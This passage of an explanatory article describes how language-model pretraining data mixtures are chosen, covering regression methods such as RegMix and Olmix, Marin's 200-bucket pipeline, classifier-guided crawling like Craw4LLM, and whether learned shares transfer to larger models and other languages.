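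Rebalancing also reduced the models' general knowledge of the web less than filtering did. On ordinary held-out pages, a model trained on random text had a perplexity of 12.1, where lower is better. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised this to 14.7, while matching only the filtered data's shares of each kind of text raised it to 12.9.

### Learning the targets from small training runs

A program chose the shares in these experiments. An early method of this kind was DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023. It trained a small model and, during training, raised the shares of the categories where the model lagged most. It used no test questions, and the shares found with a model of 280 million parameters also improved one with 8 billion.

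*RegMix* (2024) instead chooses the shares with a statistical method called regression, which it uses to predict how well a small model performs from the share of each category. The method depends on rank invariance, the assumption that if one mixture beats another in small models, it will also do so in large ones.

Wettig and colleagues followed this method with some changes:

1. They generated 512 random mixtures and trained a model of 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each.
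2. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to questions from MMLU, the test of school and university knowledge, and HellaSwag.
3. They fitted a regression to the 512 results.
4. They searched millions of other mixtures for the one with the best predicted result, ruling out any that raised a category to more than 6.5 times its natural share, so that no text would have to repeat.

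The 512 runs took about 360 hours on one high-end processor, roughly twice as long as training a single 1.4-billion-parameter model. Across 50 mixtures that the team held back as a check, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at about 0.9.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared several kinds of regression while developing the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. A simple formula, fitted separately for each test, gave the best mixtures:

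*predicted loss = c + e^(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …)*

Here *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the shares of the categories, and the regression estimates *c* and the *a* values. A lower loss is better, so a strongly negative *a* means the category helps on that test. In the invented example below, *c* is 0.5. Science pages have an *a* of −1.0 for exam questions and −0.2 for practical questions, while tutorials have −0.2 for exam questions and −1.0 for practical questions.

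| Mixture | Loss on exam questions | Loss on practical questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All science pages | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| All tutorials | 1.32 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Half of each | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

For any single test, this formula would put the whole corpus into one category. The mixture scores best here only because different text helps on each test, and a third category that helped on neither would get no share. The choice of tests therefore largely determines the targets. Wettig and colleagues' target for science and technology was 26.3% when they optimised for MMLU alone and 2.3% for HellaSwag alone. For tutorials, the targets were 5.3% for MMLU and 20.2% for HellaSwag.

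Chen and colleagues restrained the formula in two ways. One was a ceiling on repetition:

*share ≤ allowed passes × tokens available ÷ tokens in the training run*

If the text can be repeated at most four times, the 10 billion tokens of fiction in the earlier example can fill at most 4% of a one-trillion-token run. The second limit was a penalty on mixtures far from the corpus's natural shares. The penalty made the predicted results worse but improved the actual results of models with 1 billion parameters, because the predictions contain errors and an extreme mixture's good predicted result is more likely to come from those errors.

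In a test that imitated a real project, with five rounds of changes to the datasets, a mixture found this way improved results by 11.6% over the natural shares. The best mixture needed a third of the training steps to match the natural mixture's final performance.

### Marin's 200 buckets

Marin, the open-source project, applied the same approach in 2026 at the scale of a large training run. Its pipeline, Datakit, started from 152 datasets and 25.25 trillion tokens. Held explains that Datakit sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, for a total of 200 buckets. The cutoffs between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics. Removing duplicates and leaked test answers left about 23.1 trillion tokens, an average of roughly 115 billion per bucket.

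Datakit keeps the lower bands, whereas a filter would delete them. Held argues that models will be given a lot of messy text in use, so some of it is worth including in training. The Marin team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the bucket weights. Chen and colleagues recommend at least three runs per category plus three more, which comes to 603 runs for 200 buckets. Marin ran more than enough by this rule, although Chen and colleagues derived it from tests with 6 to 24 categories.

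Marin (2026) derived its 40 topics automatically. A program grouped documents into 5,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, and a table assigns each cluster to a topic. This saves labour, but such clusters may not separate registers. When Wettig and colleagues clustered their corpus in a similar way, the clusters matched their topic labels much better than their format labels, and using 576 clusters instead of 24 hardly changed that. A short story about a hospital and a leaflet about one could therefore easily end up in the same group.

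### Choosing pages during the crawl

Reweighting can only use pages that a crawler has already saved. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) instead selects pages during the crawl. It gives priority to pages that score well on DCLM's quality classifier, whereas most crawlers favor pages or sites that are prominent in the web's links, as Common Crawl does with harmonic centrality.

The crawler starts from 10,000 random addresses, downloads the pages they link to, and scores each one. The 10,000 best-scoring pages join the corpus, and the crawler follows their links in the next round. This works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages.

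The researchers simulated this on a stored collection of 900 million English pages, stopping at 20 million, and trained models with 411 million parameters on the results. The table gives the models' scores on DCLM's Core measure.

| How the crawler chose its 20 million pages | Core |
|---|---|
| Most incoming links first | 15.6 |
| At random | 17.5 |
| Craw4LLM | 21.3 |
| For comparison, pages from the best-scoring tenth of all 900 million | 22.4 |

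Craw4LLM reached 95% of the best possible score with 2.2% of the pages. Yu and colleagues estimated that a crawler guided by links would have to collect and then filter 96 million pages to do as well, so Craw4LLM needed 21% as many.

This overstates the saving for website owners, because Craw4LLM has to download a page before it can score it. In total, it had to download about 46 million pages, 48% as many as the other crawler.

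A version that uses fewer resources scores only a few pages from each site. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a Common Crawl Foundation study, found that about half of the variation in quality scores lies between hosts and half within them. A crawler could therefore sample three pages from each host and download more only from hosts whose pages score well. In simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per download as taking the same number from every host, though the ratio fell to 1.7 as the crawl grew. Ostendorff did not train a model on the collected pages, so the effect on model performance is unknown.

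Choosing pages during the crawl is harder to undo than filtering them afterwards. Researchers can rebuild a filtered corpus from the archive, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4, but a page that no crawler saved may no longer be online. Ostendorff warns that crawling guided by a classifier's scores could under-represent languages, regions and kinds of content that the classifier rates poorly, and suggests reserving part of the crawl for broader exploration.

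### Learned targets and human quotas

The makers of the British National Corpus 2014 chose their shares by judgement, while WebOrganizer's shares came from a search for those that gave the best scores on MMLU and HellaSwag. The next table compares them. The categories match only roughly. For example, WebOrganizer counts newspaper interviews as transcripts and puts editorials with other non-fiction.

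| Kind of text | Share of the crawled corpus | Learned target | British National Corpus 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% | 20% |
| Fiction and other creative writing | 1.9% | 0.3% | 20% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 3.1% | 20% |
| Speech, or transcripts of it | 2.5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% | no category |

The linguists and the learned targets both raise the share of academic writing above its level in a crawl. The linguists also deliberately increased fiction and speech, but the learned targets reduce both. The learned target for user reviews, which the linguists also sampled, was 0.0%.

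Linguists who follow Biber want a corpus to include the full range of a language, so they consider a category with no text a failure. The regression can leave a category empty because it did not help with the chosen tests. Chen and colleagues found that topic mixtures improved when some of the trial runs left out whole topics, probably because the best mixtures exclude a few. As they relaxed the limit on repetition, the share of software development rose and the share of literature, a topic that covers criticism and philosophy, fell. The extra literature had apparently been included because the limit kept the model from repeating text that raised test scores more.

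Optimising for test scores does not always reduce the share of fiction. DCLM's classifier, which also raises scores, increased creative writing from 1.9% of the corpus to 5.4%. Two successful methods therefore changed the share in opposite directions, which suggests that these tests are a poor guide to how much fiction a model needs.

One advantage of the learned targets over human quotas is that a developer can train a model on each mixture and compare the results. This partly answers Váradi's complaint that quotas rest on subjective judgement, but the comparison covers only what the tests measure, and choosing the tests also requires judgement.

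Developers could combine the two approaches by adding a minimum share for each register, much as Chen and colleagues added a maximum based on supply. They could then measure how much a 5% minimum for fiction lowers scores on the other tests, and decide whether to accept the loss.

### Do the weights carry over to large models and other languages?

Rank invariance, meaning that small models rank mixtures in the same order as large ones, holds fairly well over the range that researchers have checked. Chen and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same mixtures. The rankings from models with 30 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from models with 1 billion, where 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 1 million parameters, the size that *RegMix* recommended, the correlation was only 0.73, although RegMix's public code builds models closer to 15 million.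 But the large models in this check trained on 100 billion tokens, and recent open-weight models train on at least 150 times as many. Wettig and colleagues also called it uncertain how well their mixtures would transfer to other model sizes.

How well small training runs predict the best dataset depends on the test. In its DataDecide project, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) found that small runs could do this with little computing for MMLU and ARC, a school science test. Predictions for HellaSwag took more computing, and those for the project's other tests were markedly less reliable. Shares of text learned from small runs may therefore suit knowledge questions better than other abilities.

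Repetition causes a more serious error. If fiction makes up 10% of a full run of one trillion tokens, the model is trained on the same 10 billion tokens of fiction ten times. In a trial one sixteenth as long, the same share uses only 6.25 billion tokens, so no story is repeated. The trial therefore makes a high share of fiction look better than it will be in the full run.

Zhou and colleagues measured this error by mixing a small collection of good Wikipedia articles with a much larger amount of FineWeb text. They judged each mixture by how well the model predicted other Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in a trial one sixteenth as long as the full run differed from the best mixture for the full run by 85 percentage points.

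They then shrank the Wikipedia collection by the same factor as the trial, so that the number of passes over it matched the full run, and the error fell to 10 points. For a collection of medical abstracts, the same correction cut the error from 70 points to 15. However, it made single short trials worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Trials of several lengths could also find the right mixture without the correction, but the two shortest together used 19% as many tokens as the full run.

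When Wettig and colleagues set the shares of both topics and formats, scores improved on eight of the nine tests, seven of which had not been used in the regression that chose the mixture. But all nine are short question-answering tests in English, so they don't measure how the mixture affected the model's grasp of other registers or languages.

English scorers are riskier to use on other languages, where their scores may mean little. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English one 0.0005, while a classifier from Nemotron-CC favoured English hosts. Craw4LLM's simulation used only English pages, but on the whole web, a crawler guided by DCLM's classifier might favour other languages for reasons unrelated to quality.

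Improving the English part of a corpus seems to help with other languages. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports that curating English text improved test results in 12 of 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% relative to the original scores. Curating each language separately gave gains of up to 16.9%, but it requires tests in each language and enough varied text to choose from. Bible and Wikipedia sites dominate FineWeb2's text in most of its languages, so a developer who wanted more conversation or news in those languages would have little of either to reweight.
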